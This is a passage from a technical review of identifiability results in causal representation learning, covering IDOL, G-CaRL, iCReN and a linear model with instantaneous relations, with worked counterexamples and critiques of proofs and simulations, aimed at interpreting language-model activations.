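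An earlier version, CITRIS, assumes that there are no instantaneous relations, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that it fails to find the causal graph when there are some. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tested CITRIS on data from a process without instantaneous relations and supplied the intervention targets, but CITRIS still did not appear to separate the true factors.

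Morioka and Hyvärinen (2023), in *Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables*, replace interventions with groups. Their method, G-CaRL, assumes that the observed variables fall into known groups and that each group reflects its own features:

x = (f¹(s¹), f²(s²), …, f^M(s^M))

Here s^m contains the features of group m, and f^m is an invertible map. In single-cell measurements, the groups could be DNA accessibility, RNA levels and protein levels. Features within a group may depend on each other in any way. Each pair of features a and b from different groups contributes a factor exp(λ_ab φ(s_a, s_b)) to the joint density, where φ is the same function for all pairs and λ_ab is the strength of the relation.

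The features can then be identified from their relations to other groups, instead of from their relations to the past as in TDRL. They are component-wise identifiable if no feature's pattern of strengths λ_ab is a linear combination of the other features' patterns. The function φ must also be asymmetric and sufficiently complex, which excludes linear Gaussian models.

Time steps can serve as groups, and text would provide this grouping automatically. Morioka and Hyvärinen then require many recordings of the series, which a corpus of texts might supply if the relations between positions were the same in every text. But G-CaRL leaves the relations within a group unrestricted, so it identifies only the lagged relations when the groups are time steps, as *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* points out.

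### Replacing independence with a sparse network

IDOL, the method of Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence*, requires neither interventions nor groups. It assumes instead that the relations between features are sparse. The model is the one behind TDRL with an additional input for the instantaneous parents, the features at the same token that influence feature i:

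z_t,i = f_i(lagged parents, instantaneous parents, ε_t,i)

The mixing map g must still be invertible, which again rules out superposition.

The proof again compares the true features z_t with alternative features ẑ_t that fit the data equally well. As before, H_ki is the derivative of true feature k with respect to alternative feature i. Write L for log p(z_t | z_(t−1)), with L_k and L_kl for its derivatives with respect to the present features. TDRL could set the mixed derivative of the alternative log-density to zero for every pair. IDOL can do so only for pairs i and j that have no line between them in the alternative features' Markov network, given the past. For such a pair,

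Σ_k L_kk · H_ki H_kj + Σ_(k–l) L_kl · (H_ki H_lj + H_li H_kj) + Σ_k L_k · ∂H_ki/∂ẑ_t,j + ∂² log |det H| / ∂ẑ_t,i ∂ẑ_t,j = 0

The second sum is new and runs over the lines k–l of the true Markov network. Differentiating with respect to a past feature removes the last term, as it did for TDRL. This leaves linear equations in 2n + |E| unknowns, where |E| is the number of lines. The unknowns are n products H_ki H_kj, n derivatives of H, and one bracket for each line. A chain of three features has two lines, so it has 8 unknowns, compared with 6 without instantaneous relations.

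This step works under two assumptions. The density p(z_t | z_(t−1)) must be positive everywhere and three times differentiable. Sufficient variability must also hold, which now means that the past features provide 2n + |E| linearly independent equations. The paper's wording seems to require each past feature to provide all of them by itself. That would be impossible with sparse relations, because a past feature has no effect on most of the terms, so the requirement has to apply to the equations from all past features combined.

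All the unknowns are then zero, with two consequences for any alternative features i and j that have no line between them:

- No true feature depends on both ẑ_i and ẑ_j.
- If a line joins true features k and l, they cannot depend on ẑ_i and ẑ_j respectively.

To prove the second consequence, suppose H_ki H_lj were nonzero. By the first consequence, H_kj and H_li would both be zero, so the bracket would equal H_ki H_lj and could not be zero.

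These restrictions don't apply to alternative features that have a line between them. If lines join every pair, any blend is allowed. Li and colleagues therefore choose the alternative that fits the data with the fewest lines. No alternative can have fewer lines than the true network. Because H is invertible, we can number the alternative features so that every H_kk is nonzero. If the true network had a line k–l that the alternative lacked, the second consequence would require H_kk H_ll = 0, but both factors are nonzero. Every true line therefore appears in the alternative network, so an alternative with the fewest lines has exactly the true ones.

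### Intimate neighbours in a chain of three features

Having the right network does not yet exclude all blends. Take a chain in which feature 1 influences feature 2 and feature 2 influences feature 3. Given the past, the density has the form

a(z_1, z_2) · b(z_2, z_3)

If we blend feature 2 into feature 1 by setting ẑ_1 = z_1 + z_2 and leave the other two features alone, the first factor becomes a(ẑ_1 − ẑ_2, ẑ_2), which still contains only features 1 and 2. The network is unchanged, so we cannot reject this blend by counting lines.

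Blending feature 1 into feature 2 instead, with ẑ_2 = z_2 + z_1, turns the second factor into b(ẑ_2 − ẑ_1, ẑ_3). This factor contains all three features, which adds a line between features 1 and 3, so the requirement of fewest lines rules out the blend. The extra line appears because feature 3 is a neighbour of feature 2 but not of feature 1.

Feature l is an intimate neighbour of feature k if a line joins them and l also has a line to every other neighbour of k. These are the neighbours that can be blended into k without adding a line. In the chain, feature 2 is an intimate neighbour of features 1 and 3, because neither has any other neighbours. Feature 2 has no intimate neighbours, because no line joins features 1 and 3.

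Adding adjacent tokens gives the features more neighbours. Suppose each feature also influences its own value at the next token. Feature 1 at token t−1 then has a line to feature 1 at token t but not to feature 2 at token t. If we used the blend ẑ_1 = z_1 + z_2 at every token, the factor connecting feature 1 to its past would also contain feature 2, which would create new lines.

The past does not help feature 3 in this way. Feature 3 at token t−1 and feature 2 at token t both influence feature 3 at token t, and a Markov network has a line between any two parents of the same child. The next token does help, because feature 3 at token t+1 has a line to feature 3 at token t but none to feature 2 at token t.

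| Feature at token t | Intimate neighbour within the token | Neighbour in an adjacent token that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Feature 1 at token t−1 |
| 2 | None | Not needed |
| 3 | 2 | Feature 3 at token t+1 |

With one token on either side, all three sets of intimate neighbours are empty. Li and colleagues prove that the features are then component-wise identifiable. Their theorem also allows a feature to have an intimate neighbour if it directly influences a feature that has none.

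Adding tokens raises the variability requirement to 2n equations for each token in the window, plus one for each line. For the chain over three tokens, this is 18 plus 16, or 34 equations instead of 8. A process whose relations reach back only one token can never meet this condition as written, because the required variation has to come from the token before the window, here t−2. That token directly affects only t−1, so the coefficients for tokens t and t+1 are all zero. To avoid this, *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* keeps the count for a single token and adds a separate condition for relations between neighbouring tokens.

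### Turning lines into arrows

Once each feature is identified, one can treat the features as observed and test which are independent given which others. Assuming that influences never cancel exactly, two features have an arrow between them if no set of other features makes them independent. These tests also remove the extra lines that a Markov network has between parents of a common child. Lagged arrows always point forward in time, but finding the direction of instantaneous arrows requires a further argument.

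Li and colleagues assume that two features with an instantaneous arrow between them never have exactly the same lagged parents. Some past feature p therefore directly influences one of them, say feature 1, but not the other, feature 2. If feature 1 influences feature 2, the arrows are p → 1 → 2, and p and feature 2 become independent once we know feature 1. If feature 2 influences feature 1, the arrows are p → 1 ← 2, and knowing feature 1 makes p and feature 2 dependent instead. We can therefore use the data to tell which direction the instantaneous arrow points.

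This assumption is easy to violate. In the two-feature example with B_1 rows (0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0), both features have the same single lagged parent, feature 1 at the previous token, so no past feature can determine the direction of the instantaneous dependence between them. Such pairs could plausibly occur in text too. For example, a feature for months and a feature for full dates might respond to the same earlier words.

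### What the past has to change

The variability condition is a strong requirement because some of its coefficients describe the coupling between features at the same token. Suppose

z_t,2 = c · z_t,1 + ε_t,2

where ε_t,2 is Gaussian with variance v, the past may determine both c and v, and feature 2 influences no other feature at that token. Then

L_22 = −1/v

L_12 = c/v

If v is the same for every past, L_22 never changes, so feature 2 has the same problem as a feature with fixed Gaussian innovations in TDRL. A changing variance was enough to rule out the rotation in TDRL, but it is not enough here. As long as c is constant, L_12 is always −c times L_22, so the two coefficients change proportionally and cannot supply independent equations. The past also has to change c, which is how strongly feature 1 acts on feature 2.

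*Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* states that the condition cannot hold with instantaneous relations if each innovation is the sum of a function of the present features and a function of the past ones, as it is in every linear model.

Some relations in text probably change in the required way. English capitalises the names of months and French does not, so a feature for month names should raise a feature for capital letters after English text but not after French text. But the condition requires independent variation for every line in the network. With 3,000 features that have two neighbours each on average, there are 3,000 lines, and the variation must supply 9,000 equations. It would be surprising if every one of those couplings varied.

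Li and colleagues reply that the assumption is common in this field and "not excessively restrictive". In their example of a moving body, the changes of one joint should not be a linear combination of the changes of the others. They add that if the assumption holds only partly, one can still identify groups of features as a whole. This reply seems to miss the hardest part of the condition, which is whether the past changes the couplings between features. It mainly addresses whether the features themselves vary enough.

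Their case for sparsity is better, since few joints of a body are directly connected. If some intimate neighbours remain, a true feature can be mixed only with those neighbours. They compare this to recovering a car as a whole instead of its wheels and body separately, which may be enough to model how the car interacts with other objects. But a merged feature would hide the instantaneous relation that an interpretability researcher wanted to find.

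The body also fits poorly with the assumption of positive density. A rigid bone fixes the distance between two joints, so most combinations of joint positions are impossible and have density zero.

### IDOL's simulations

Li and colleagues train IDOL much as Yao and colleagues trained TDRL, but they add a penalty on the absolute values of the entries in the Jacobian of the network that computes the innovations. This penalty is a proxy for the number of lines, although it penalizes arrows. Computing the Jacobian slows training on high-dimensional data.

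The simulated features follow

z_t,i = (1 + r(past) + z_t,i−1) · ε_t,i

where r is a LeakyReLU, a function that shrinks negative inputs, applied to a weighted sum of the past features. Feature i−1 thus influences feature i at the same token, except in dataset D, which has no instantaneous relations. The innovations are Gaussian with mean zero and multiply everything else, so one feature changes how widely another varies but never raises or lowers its average value. The past and the instantaneous parent jointly set this spread, which helps to meet the variability condition. These relations are quite different from a feature for "appeals" making one for "affirmed" more active.

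The table gives the average MCC over three seeds on datasets with sparse relations. The β-VAE is an autoencoder that ignores time. iCITRIS ran out of memory on the largest dataset.

| Dataset | Features | IDOL | TDRL | G-CaRL | iCITRIS | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.906 | 0.822 | 0.849 |
| B | 5 | 0.914 | 0.873 | 0.625 | 0.412 | 0.411 |
| C | 8 | 0.980 | 0.900 | 0.585 | 0.423 | 0.409 |
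| F | 16 | 0.975 | 0.590 | 0.523 | – | 0.432 |

The informative comparison is between IDOL and TDRL. Their scores differ by less than the standard deviation across seeds on dataset A, but by a very large amount on dataset F. We can learn little about G-CaRL and iCITRIS from their scores, because Li and colleagues gave them random groups and random interventions instead of the information they require.

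IDOL also scored 0.977 on dataset D. Its score dropped to 0.787 on dataset E, which has eight features and dense lagged relations, as one would expect if sparsity matters. Removing the sparsity penalty, a more direct test, lowered the average MCC only from 0.860 to 0.850, with standard deviations of about 0.05. Li and colleagues call the penalty crucial based on this comparison, but the difference could easily be chance.

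They also show the estimated relations for dataset A. The true graph has four lagged arrows and two instantaneous ones. The weakest estimate for a true arrow was 0.35, and the strongest for an arrow that does not exist was 0.18, so a threshold between these values would recover the whole graph. This is good evidence that the method can work, though only for three features.

Further tests show how the results depend on the data:

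- **Number of features:** the MCC fell from 0.980 with 8 features to 0.924 with 24 and 0.864 with 32.
- **Sample size:** on dataset A, the MCC was 0.853 with 1,000 samples, 0.912 with 25,000 and 0.965 with 100,000.
- **Noise in the mixing:** as the noise setting rose from 0.1 to 0.7, the MCC fell from 0.926 to 0.610.
- **Missing time steps:** with a randomly subsampled series, the MCC was 0.786. A penalty for dense mixing raised it to 0.837, again a difference smaller than the standard deviation.

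### Forecasting human motion

Li and colleagues also tested IDOL on two collections of human motion recordings, treating the joints as hidden features. They measured how well the model forecast motion and reported errors 4% to 34% lower than the most competitive baseline's on most tasks.

A harder version passed one collection through an additional linear transformation. IDOL had the lowest mean squared error for all six motions at all three forecast lengths. Some margins were substantial, such as for walking at 250 steps, where IDOL's error was 0.104, compared with 0.141 for the forecasting model MICN and 0.143 for TDRL. Others were tiny, such as 0.082 against MICN's 0.083 for "discussion" at 125 steps. MICN is a useful baseline because IDOL's encoder is built on it here.

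On recordings of running with 117 measurements, IDOL had a forecasting error of 0.110 at 25 steps, compared with 0.448 for TDRL. FITS, a compact forecasting model, had an even lower error of 0.076. FITS does not try to identify hidden features, so a low forecasting error is not evidence that a model has found the right ones. The experiments do not directly compare IDOL's features with the joints.

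### Using labelled changes in the innovations

*Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) introduces iCReN, whose theorem relaxes part of IDOL's variability condition by using an observed label, such as the season or an experimental condition. iCReN assumes that the distributions of the innovations change with the label, while the functions f_i and the mixing map stay the same.

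The number of independent equations is still 2n + |E|, but the equations can now come from combinations of labels and pasts. This helps with additive Gaussian innovations, for which IDOL's condition can fail. In the example above, the label could change the variance v while the past changes the coupling c. But the past must still change c, so the general limit on IDOL's condition also applies to iCReN.

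iCReN also finds the arrows differently. If the labels change the innovations in enough ways, for example through both the mean and the variance of a Gaussian, the innovations themselves are identifiable. The nonzero entries of the Jacobian from features to innovations then give the arrows, including their directions. This removes the assumption that linked features have different lagged parents.

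The paper's simulations include an independent test of IDOL. They use five features, nonlinear transitions and mixing, and 65,536 samples from 256 labelled environments with different Gaussian innovations. The F1 score combines the share of estimated arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that are found. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | MCC | F1, instantaneous arrows | F1, lagged arrows |
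|---|---|---|---|
| iCReN, classifying the label | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.980 |
| IDOL | 0.468 | 0.225 | 0.480 |
| G-CaRL | 0.764 | – | 0.440 |
| β-VAE | 0.482 | – | – |

IDOL did no better here than an autoencoder that ignores time. The comparison favours iCReN, because IDOL does not use the labels and assumes that the innovations keep the same distribution. Still, IDOL scored 0.468 here and 0.914 on its own five-feature dataset, which suggests that its high scores depend heavily on how the simulated features behave. Reducing the mixing map from three layers to one raised IDOL's MCC considerably, but it stayed below iCReN's.

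For text, the label could be a document's genre or source. The innovations would have to change with the label while the relations between features stayed the same, but a change from legal prose to computer code might well alter both.

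## The linear model and its remaining ambiguities

If mixing and relations are both linear, the features are identifiable under much simpler conditions, as long as no feature influences another at the same token. Kun Zhang and Aapo Hyvärinen proved this in *A General Linear Non-Gaussian State-Space Model* (2011). Their model is

x_t = A z_t + e_t

z_t = Σ_τ B_τ z_(t−τ) + ε_t

where e_t is measurement noise. As Yao and colleagues restate the conditions, the noise and the innovations must be independent of each other and across time, and at most one innovation may be Gaussian. The measurement noise can have any distribution.

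The reason is easiest to see without measurement noise, with a single lag and an invertible A. Then

x_t = A B A⁻¹ x_(t−1) + A ε_t

The innovations are independent of the past, so regressing each activation on the previous one recovers A B A⁻¹ and leaves the residual A ε_t. This residual is a linear mixture of independent variables, so basic ICA recovers A, up to the order and scale of its columns. B then follows from A B A⁻¹.

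Measurement noise makes the problem harder, because the remainder also contains the noise. Zhang and Hyvärinen therefore first use the temporal information to find the subspace that the features occupy. They then separate the features within that subspace using multichannel blind deconvolution, which extends ICA to sources that reach the observations with delays. They applied the method to stock indices and to magnetic recordings of brain activity.

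Yao and colleagues built LEAP's second theorem on this result. They show that two equivalent models can differ only by a linear map and a constant, and treat that map as the matrix A of the 2011 model. They also require the lagged matrix B to be invertible, which excludes features that follow the same combination of past values. This is stricter than necessary for linear mixing without measurement noise, because the regression leaves A ε_t whatever the rank of B. The rank matters more when there is measurement noise, because any part of the features that has no effect on later tokens looks much like noise.

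### Why IDOL's theorem does not carry over

In their preprint on language models, Song and colleagues add instantaneous relations to the linear model. They adopt IDOL's assumptions and apply its theorem to get component-wise identifiability. Because the mixing is linear, the remaining one-variable transformation of each feature must be a rescaling.

That last step is correct, but the variability condition cannot hold. Song and colleagues say so in the version they published at NeurIPS 2025, which replaces the proof.

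Their argument is about the rank of a matrix. In a linear model, the map between two equivalent sets of features is a constant matrix, so its derivatives vanish from IDOL's equations. This reduces the number of unknowns from 2n + |E| to n + |E|, where |E| is the number of lines in the Markov network. The past must still provide n + |E| independent equations, whose coefficients are the second derivatives of log p(z_t | z_(t−1)).

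Write K for I − M. With one lag, the innovation of feature a is

ε_a = Σ_i K_ai z_t,i − Σ_j B_aj z_(t−1),j

and the log-density is the sum of the terms log p_a(ε_a) plus a constant. Differentiating with respect to features i and j at token t gives

L_ij = Σ_a K_ai K_aj ψ_a

where ψ_a is the second derivative of log p_a at ε_a. The past affects ψ_a, but it does not affect K. Every coefficient is therefore a fixed combination of the same n functions ψ_1, …, ψ_n. However many pasts we use, the matrix of coefficients has rank at most n, and a single line in the network already requires n + 1. The chain of three features has two lines, so it needs rank 5 and can have at most 3.

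The paper's simulations use Laplace innovations, for which every ψ_a is zero away from the peak, so the equations contain no information.

Song and colleagues infer that any line in the instantaneous network makes the features unidentifiable. The rank argument does not quite prove this, since IDOL's condition is only sufficient, and another proof might manage without it. But for two features we can solve the equations and see what they allow. Suppose feature 1 influences feature 2 within a token with coefficient 0.5, and look for alternative features that have no line between them. If ψ_1 and ψ_2 vary separately, the equations become

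H_11 H_12 = 0

H_21 H_22 = 0.5 (H_11 H_22 + H_21 H_12)

where H_ki is again the derivative of true feature k with respect to alternative feature i. Setting H_12 to zero gives H_21 = 0.5 H_11, and setting H_11 to zero gives the same solution with the alternative features swapped. Up to scale, the alternative features are therefore

ẑ_1 = z_1

ẑ_2 = z_2 − 0.5 z_1

The second one is a mixture of the true features, equal to feature 2 minus the influence of feature 1 at the same token.

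### What the autocovariances determine

The replacement proof starts from the autocovariances of the activations, meaning the covariances between activations k tokens apart:

R(k) = E[x_t x_(t−k)ᵀ]

Solving the model for z_t and multiplying by A gives

x_t = Σ_τ C_τ x_(t−τ) + A K⁻¹ ε_t

C_τ = A K⁻¹ B_τ A⁻¹

If A has more rows than columns, A⁻¹ stands for a left inverse. A matrix with more columns than rows has no left inverse, so the proof does not cover models with more features than activation entries.

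Multiply the first equation by x_(t−k)ᵀ and take expectations. For k of at least 1, the innovation is independent of the earlier activation, which leaves

R(k) = Σ_τ C_τ R(k−τ)

where R(−k) is the transpose of R(k). With a single lag this is R(1) = C R(0), so C = R(1) R(0)⁻¹. With q lags, the equations for k = 1, …, q form a linear system for C_1, …, C_q. Its coefficient matrix is the covariance matrix of q consecutive activations, stacked into one long vector.

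Song and colleagues state that this matrix is always invertible, because the innovations prevent any exact linear relation between the activations. This is true if there are as many features as activation entries. With fewer features, the activations fill only a subspace, and the matrix is singular. This is easy to fix by first expressing the activations in coordinates of that subspace.

Once the C_τ are known, the case k = 0 gives the covariance of the remainder:

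R(0) − Σ_τ C_τ R(τ)ᵀ = A K⁻¹ (A K⁻¹)ᵀ

Here the innovations have variance 1, which is only a convention, since the scale of each feature is free.

Now take a second model, with matrices Â, K̂ and B̂_τ, that has the same autocovariances. Both models have the same C_τ and the same remainder covariance. Two matrices of full column rank that give the same product with their own transposes can differ only by an orthogonal matrix U:

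Â K̂⁻¹ = A K⁻¹ U

The columns of A and Â also span the same space, so Â = A S for some invertible matrix S. Substituting this into the equation above gives K̂ = Uᵀ K S, and the equality of the C_τ then gives B̂_τ = Uᵀ B_τ S.

The autocovariances can take us no further. They are second-order statistics, and U is the same rotation that makes Gaussian features ambiguous. The last step therefore uses the full distribution, although the theorem is worded as if the autocovariances were enough. Since ẑ_t = S⁻¹ z_t, the innovations of the second model are

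ε̂_t = Uᵀ ε_t

Both sets of innovations must be independent, and at most one of the true innovations is Gaussian. By the theorem behind ICA, Uᵀ can then only reorder the innovations and flip their signs. Such a matrix is called a signed permutation, written P. The result is

ε̂_t = P ε_t

Â = A S

I − M̂ = P (I − M) S

B̂_τ = P B_τ S

The theorem has four assumptions:

- **Innovations:** they are independent across features and tokens, with mean 0 and variance 1.
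- **Rank:** A has full column rank, and so does the lagged matrix for the longest lag.
- **Stability:** the features do not grow without limit over time. The formula that Song and colleagues give for this condition leaves out M, which has to be included because instantaneous relations can make a process unstable.
- **Non-Gaussianity:** at most one innovation is Gaussian.

In the model without instantaneous relations, M and M̂ are both zero. The third equation becomes I = P S, so S only reorders the features and flips their signs. This is the 2011 result for data without measurement noise. If M may be nonzero, the same equation leaves S almost free. We can choose any acyclic M̂ we like and set

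S = K⁻¹ Pᵀ (I − M̂)

and the result is an equivalent model with exactly that M̂. The activations therefore cannot contradict any acyclic instantaneous graph, including a graph with no edges. Song and colleagues state the consequence plainly: without more structure on M or B_τ, component-wise identifiability is impossible.

The freedom comes entirely from the unknown mixing matrix. If the features were observed directly, Â and A would both be the identity matrix, so S would be too, and I − M̂ = P(I − M). If M is acyclic, this is possible only when P is the identity. This is why non-Gaussian noise is enough to determine instantaneous effects between observed variables. *Learning Temporal Causal Structure via Smooth Differentiable Optimization* (2026) lists non-Gaussian noise and Gaussian noise with equal variances as two common sufficient conditions for such data, where covariances alone are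 not enough. Assuming equal variances does not help with hidden features, because we can always rescale the features to make the variances equal.

### An instantaneous edge absorbed into the lagged relations

A small example, which does not come from any of these papers, makes the ambiguity concrete. Let feature 1 respond to month names and feature 2 to full dates, with

z_t,1 = 0.5 z_(t−1),1 + ε_t,1

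z_t,2 = 0.8 z_(t−1),2 + 0.5 z_t,1 + ε_t,2

Each feature influences its own next value, and feature 1 influences feature 2 at the same token. Now define u_1 = z_1 and u_2 = z_2 − 0.5 z_1, the alternative features that solved IDOL's equations. Substituting z_2 = u_2 + 0.5 u_1 gives

u_t,1 = 0.5 u_(t−1),1 + ε_t,1

u_t,2 = 0.8 u_(t−1),2 + 0.4 u_(t−1),1 + ε_t,2

The absorbed model has the same innovations, but it replaces the instantaneous edge with a lagged edge from feature 1 to feature 2, with coefficient 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A month name activates the date feature at once in the original model, but one token later in the absorbed model.

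To check that the activations agree, let A have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The absorbed model then needs the mixing matrix with rows (1.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). Start both models at zero, give feature 1 an innovation of 1 at the first token, and set all other innovations to zero:

| Token | Original features z | Absorbed features u | Activation in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
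| 2 | (0.5, 0.65) | (0.5, 0.4) | (1.15, −0.15) |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.645) | (0.25, 0.52) | (0.895, −0.395) |

A regression on the previous activation gives the same matrix C for both models, with rows (0.775, −0.025) and (−0.275, 0.525). No statistic of the activations, of any order, can distinguish the two models. The MCC would not help either, since the absorbed features score about 0.98 against the original ones.

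The same substitution works for every linear model with instantaneous relations. Setting u_t = (I − M) z_t gives

x_t = A (I − M)⁻¹ u_t

u_t = Σ_τ B_τ (I − M)⁻¹ u_(t−τ) + ε_t

which has the form of the 2011 model and is therefore identifiable. The data thus determine A(I − M)⁻¹ and B_τ(I − M)⁻¹, up to order and sign. Together these two quantities give the effect of each innovation on the current activation and on all later ones. What the data leave open is how much of this effect to attribute to edges within a token.

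Labelled changes in the innovations, which iCReN uses, would not distinguish the original model from the absorbed one. Both models have the same innovations, so if the distributions of the innovations differ between legal prose and news, the difference is the same in both models.

### Corollary 1 and the diagonal of I − M

Song and colleagues try to remove the ambiguity with sparsity. In their Corollary 1, they assume that each column of M is either all zeros or has a nonzero entry in some row where every other column has a zero. In terms of the graph, every feature that influences others at the same token must influence at least one feature that has no other instantaneous parent. They state that the features are component-wise identifiable if M satisfies this assumption and one estimates the model under a sparsity constraint on M.

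In the equation I − M̂ = P(I − M)S, the matrix P only reorders rows and flips signs, so it does not change the number of nonzero entries in a column. If a column of S has two or more nonzero entries, the corresponding column of (I − M)S is a weighted sum of several columns of I − M. Each of these columns has a nonzero entry in a row where the others are zero, so that entry cannot cancel, and the sum has more nonzero entries than a single column. This contradicts the sparsity of the estimate. Every column of S therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, so S can only reorder and rescale the features.

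The example satisfies the assumption. The first column of M has its only entry in row 2, and the second column is empty. But the columns of I − M are (1, −0.5) and (0, 1), and

(1, −0.5) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1, 0)

The sum has fewer nonzero entries than the first column because the diagonal 1 of the second column cancels the −0.5. The corollary's assumption is about M, but the proof needs it to hold for I − M. An edge from feature j to feature i puts a nonzero entry in row i of column j, and column i always has a 1 in the same row. An entry that represents an edge is therefore never the only nonzero entry in its row of I − M.

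This failure is general, because the absorbed model exists for every M. That model has M̂ = 0, the sparsest possible matrix, so a sparsity constraint on M alone always selects the model with no instantaneous edges. Whenever the true M is not zero, the estimated features are mixtures and Corollary 1 is false. When M is zero, the corollary repeats the 2011 result. In practice, Song and colleagues also require M̂ to be strictly lower triangular, so that the order of the features matches on both sides of M, but this does not help because the zero matrix meets that requirement too.

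### What sparsity of the lagged relations adds

In practice, Song and colleagues penalise the lagged matrices as well. They state that both corollaries have analogues for B_τ, and that the analogue of Corollary 1 requires nonzero diagonal entries. The idea behind the proof is more promising here, because B̂_τ = P B_τ S contains no identity matrix that could cancel an edge. So if every column of B_τ has a row of its own, any mixing adds entries.

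But this requirement is very strict. The lagged matrix for the longest lag has full rank, so none of its n columns is all zeros. The nonzero entries of different columns must lie in different rows, and there are only n rows, so each row has exactly one nonzero entry. If the diagonal entries are all nonzero, the matrix must be diagonal. In a model with one lag, no feature could then influence any other feature at a later token.

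The original model in the example meets this requirement. It has two lagged edges and the absorbed model has three, so a penalty on the lagged matrix alone would select the original. But the same penalty would wrongly select the original if the absorbed model had generated the data.

Penalising both kinds of edges does not settle the example. Each model has three edges in total, counting each feature's influence on itself, and no equivalent model has fewer. The penalty that Song and colleagues use adds up the absolute values of the coefficients instead of counting them. With equal weights, the sums are

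- original: 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.8
- absorbed: 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.7

so the penalty selects the absorbed model, even if the original is true.

A third feature can reverse this. Suppose feature 3 has a lagged influence of 0.3 on itself, and feature 2 has a lagged influence of 0.6 on feature 3. Absorbing the instantaneous edge means replacing z_2 with u_2 + 0.5 u_1 wherever feature 2 acts on a later token. Feature 1 therefore gains a lagged edge to each feature that feature 2 influences, here 0.4 to feature 2 and 0.3 to feature 3.

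| Model with three features | Instantaneous edges | Lagged edges | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Absorbed | 0 | 6 | 2.9 |

Now the original has fewer edges and a smaller sum. No equivalent model has a smaller sum, provided the innovations keep variance 1. Edge counts alone would still not identify the original, because another equivalent model also has five edges. In that model, feature 2 acts on feature 3 within the token with a coefficient of 2, and the sum is 4.1.

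The two cases differ in how strongly feature 2 acts on later tokens. If feature i has no instantaneous children and shares no lagged children with feature j, absorbing an edge of strength m from j to i removes m from the sum and adds m times the total strength of feature i's lagged effects. That total is 0.8 in the two-feature example, so absorbing the edge lowers the sum. With the third feature, the total is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so absorbing the edge raises the sum.

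Suppose the absolute coefficients in each column of the absorbed model's lagged matrices N_τ, added over all lags, come to at most 1. Then no equivalent model can have a smaller total penalty than the absorbed one. Apart from reordering and changes of sign, any equivalent model has lagged matrices N_τ − N_τ M̂ for some M̂. The term N_τ M̂ can lower the sum of absolute lagged coefficients by at most the sum of the absolute entries of M̂, and the penalty on M̂ adds this amount back. So if every feature's lagged effects are weak in this sense, the data combined with an equal-weight penalty give no reason to report any instantaneous edges, even if the true model has many.

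Sparsity can select the right model only if the true relations have the smallest penalty. Other theorems also need assumptions about relations both within a token and between tokens. For example, *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* requires the estimated graph to have no more edges of either kind than the true one.

### Corollary 2 and groups of features

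Corollary 2 gives a weaker guarantee, which Song and colleagues call subspace identifiability. It assumes that the features fall into groups with no instantaneous edges between groups. If the estimate is sparse in M, each column of Â is a combination of the directions of features in a single group. A feature for month names could still be mixed with one for full dates in the same group, but not with one for legal citations in another group.

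Their proof again uses I − M̂ = P(I − M)S. Columns of M from different groups have no nonzero entries in the same rows. The same is true of I − M, because each diagonal entry lies within its own group. If a column of S mixed two groups, the corresponding column of (I − M)S would have nonzero entries in the rows of both groups, which contradicts the group structure.

The diagonal causes no trouble here. When we order the features by group, I − M is block diagonal, with one square block per group. A block can still cancel entries within its own group, as in the example, but it is invertible, so it cannot turn a nonzero combination of its features into zero. Other groups' blocks have no entries in its rows, so they cannot cancel the result.

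The conclusion also holds for the estimate selected by sparsity in M, which has M̂ = 0 and S = (I − M)⁻¹Pᵀ, because the inverse of a matrix made of such blocks has the same block structure. Each estimated feature is then a true feature minus the contributions of its instantaneous parents, which all belong to its own group. Corollary 2 therefore still appears to hold, although the estimate it describes has no instantaneous edges to interpret.

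Corollary 2's guarantee assumes a sparsity constraint on M alone, and it can fail when the lagged matrices are also penalized. Suppose the model with six lagged edges and no instantaneous ones generated the data. Each feature is then a group by itself, and a constraint on M alone recovers all three features correctly. The joint penalty instead selects the model with a sum of 2.7, which has an instantaneous edge from feature 1 to feature 2 and mixes the directions of these two groups.

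The corollary is also less informative when the groups are large. If we put all features in one group, any M satisfies the assumption, but the corollary then allows every mixture. Even a sparse graph can have very large groups, because any two features connected by a chain of instantaneous edges belong to the same group. In a random graph of 3,000 features with two neighbours each on average, about 80% of the features are in a single group. Relations in text are probably more clustered than edges in a random graph, which would make the groups smaller, but sparsity alone does not guarantee small groups.

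### The simulation behind the recovered edges

Song and colleagues nevertheless report recovering both graphs precisely in their simulation of the three-feature chain with coefficients of 0.2. The simulation's lagged matrix has the rows (0.4, 0.6, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and its M satisfies the assumption of Corollary 1, so the absorbed model should be a problem here too.

The penalties strongly favour the absorbed model. Song and colleagues penalised the coefficients in M with a weight of 10⁻³ and those in B with a weight of 10⁻⁸. The true model therefore has a penalty of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, almost all of it from the two instantaneous edges. The absorbed model has seven lagged edges and no instantaneous ones, so its penalty is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Both models fit the activations perfectly and have the same innovations. Sparsity therefore can't explain why the estimated M was correct.

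The way the data were generated may explain it. Each simulated series has only two time steps, and the features at the first step are drawn from a uniform distribution, without the instantaneous relations that hold at the second. If these draws are independent across features, basic ICA on the first step alone would recover A, and the rest of the model follows once A is known. Activations from the middle of a text have no such starting point. It is unclear whether the training procedure used this information, and the starting values of the optimisation or its penalty on large weights could also have contributed.

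The simulation does not meet the stability assumption either. With these two matrices, one combination of the features would grow by about 18% per step if the series continued. This growth is harmless over only two steps, but it means the result does not test a theorem about the autocovariances of a stable process.

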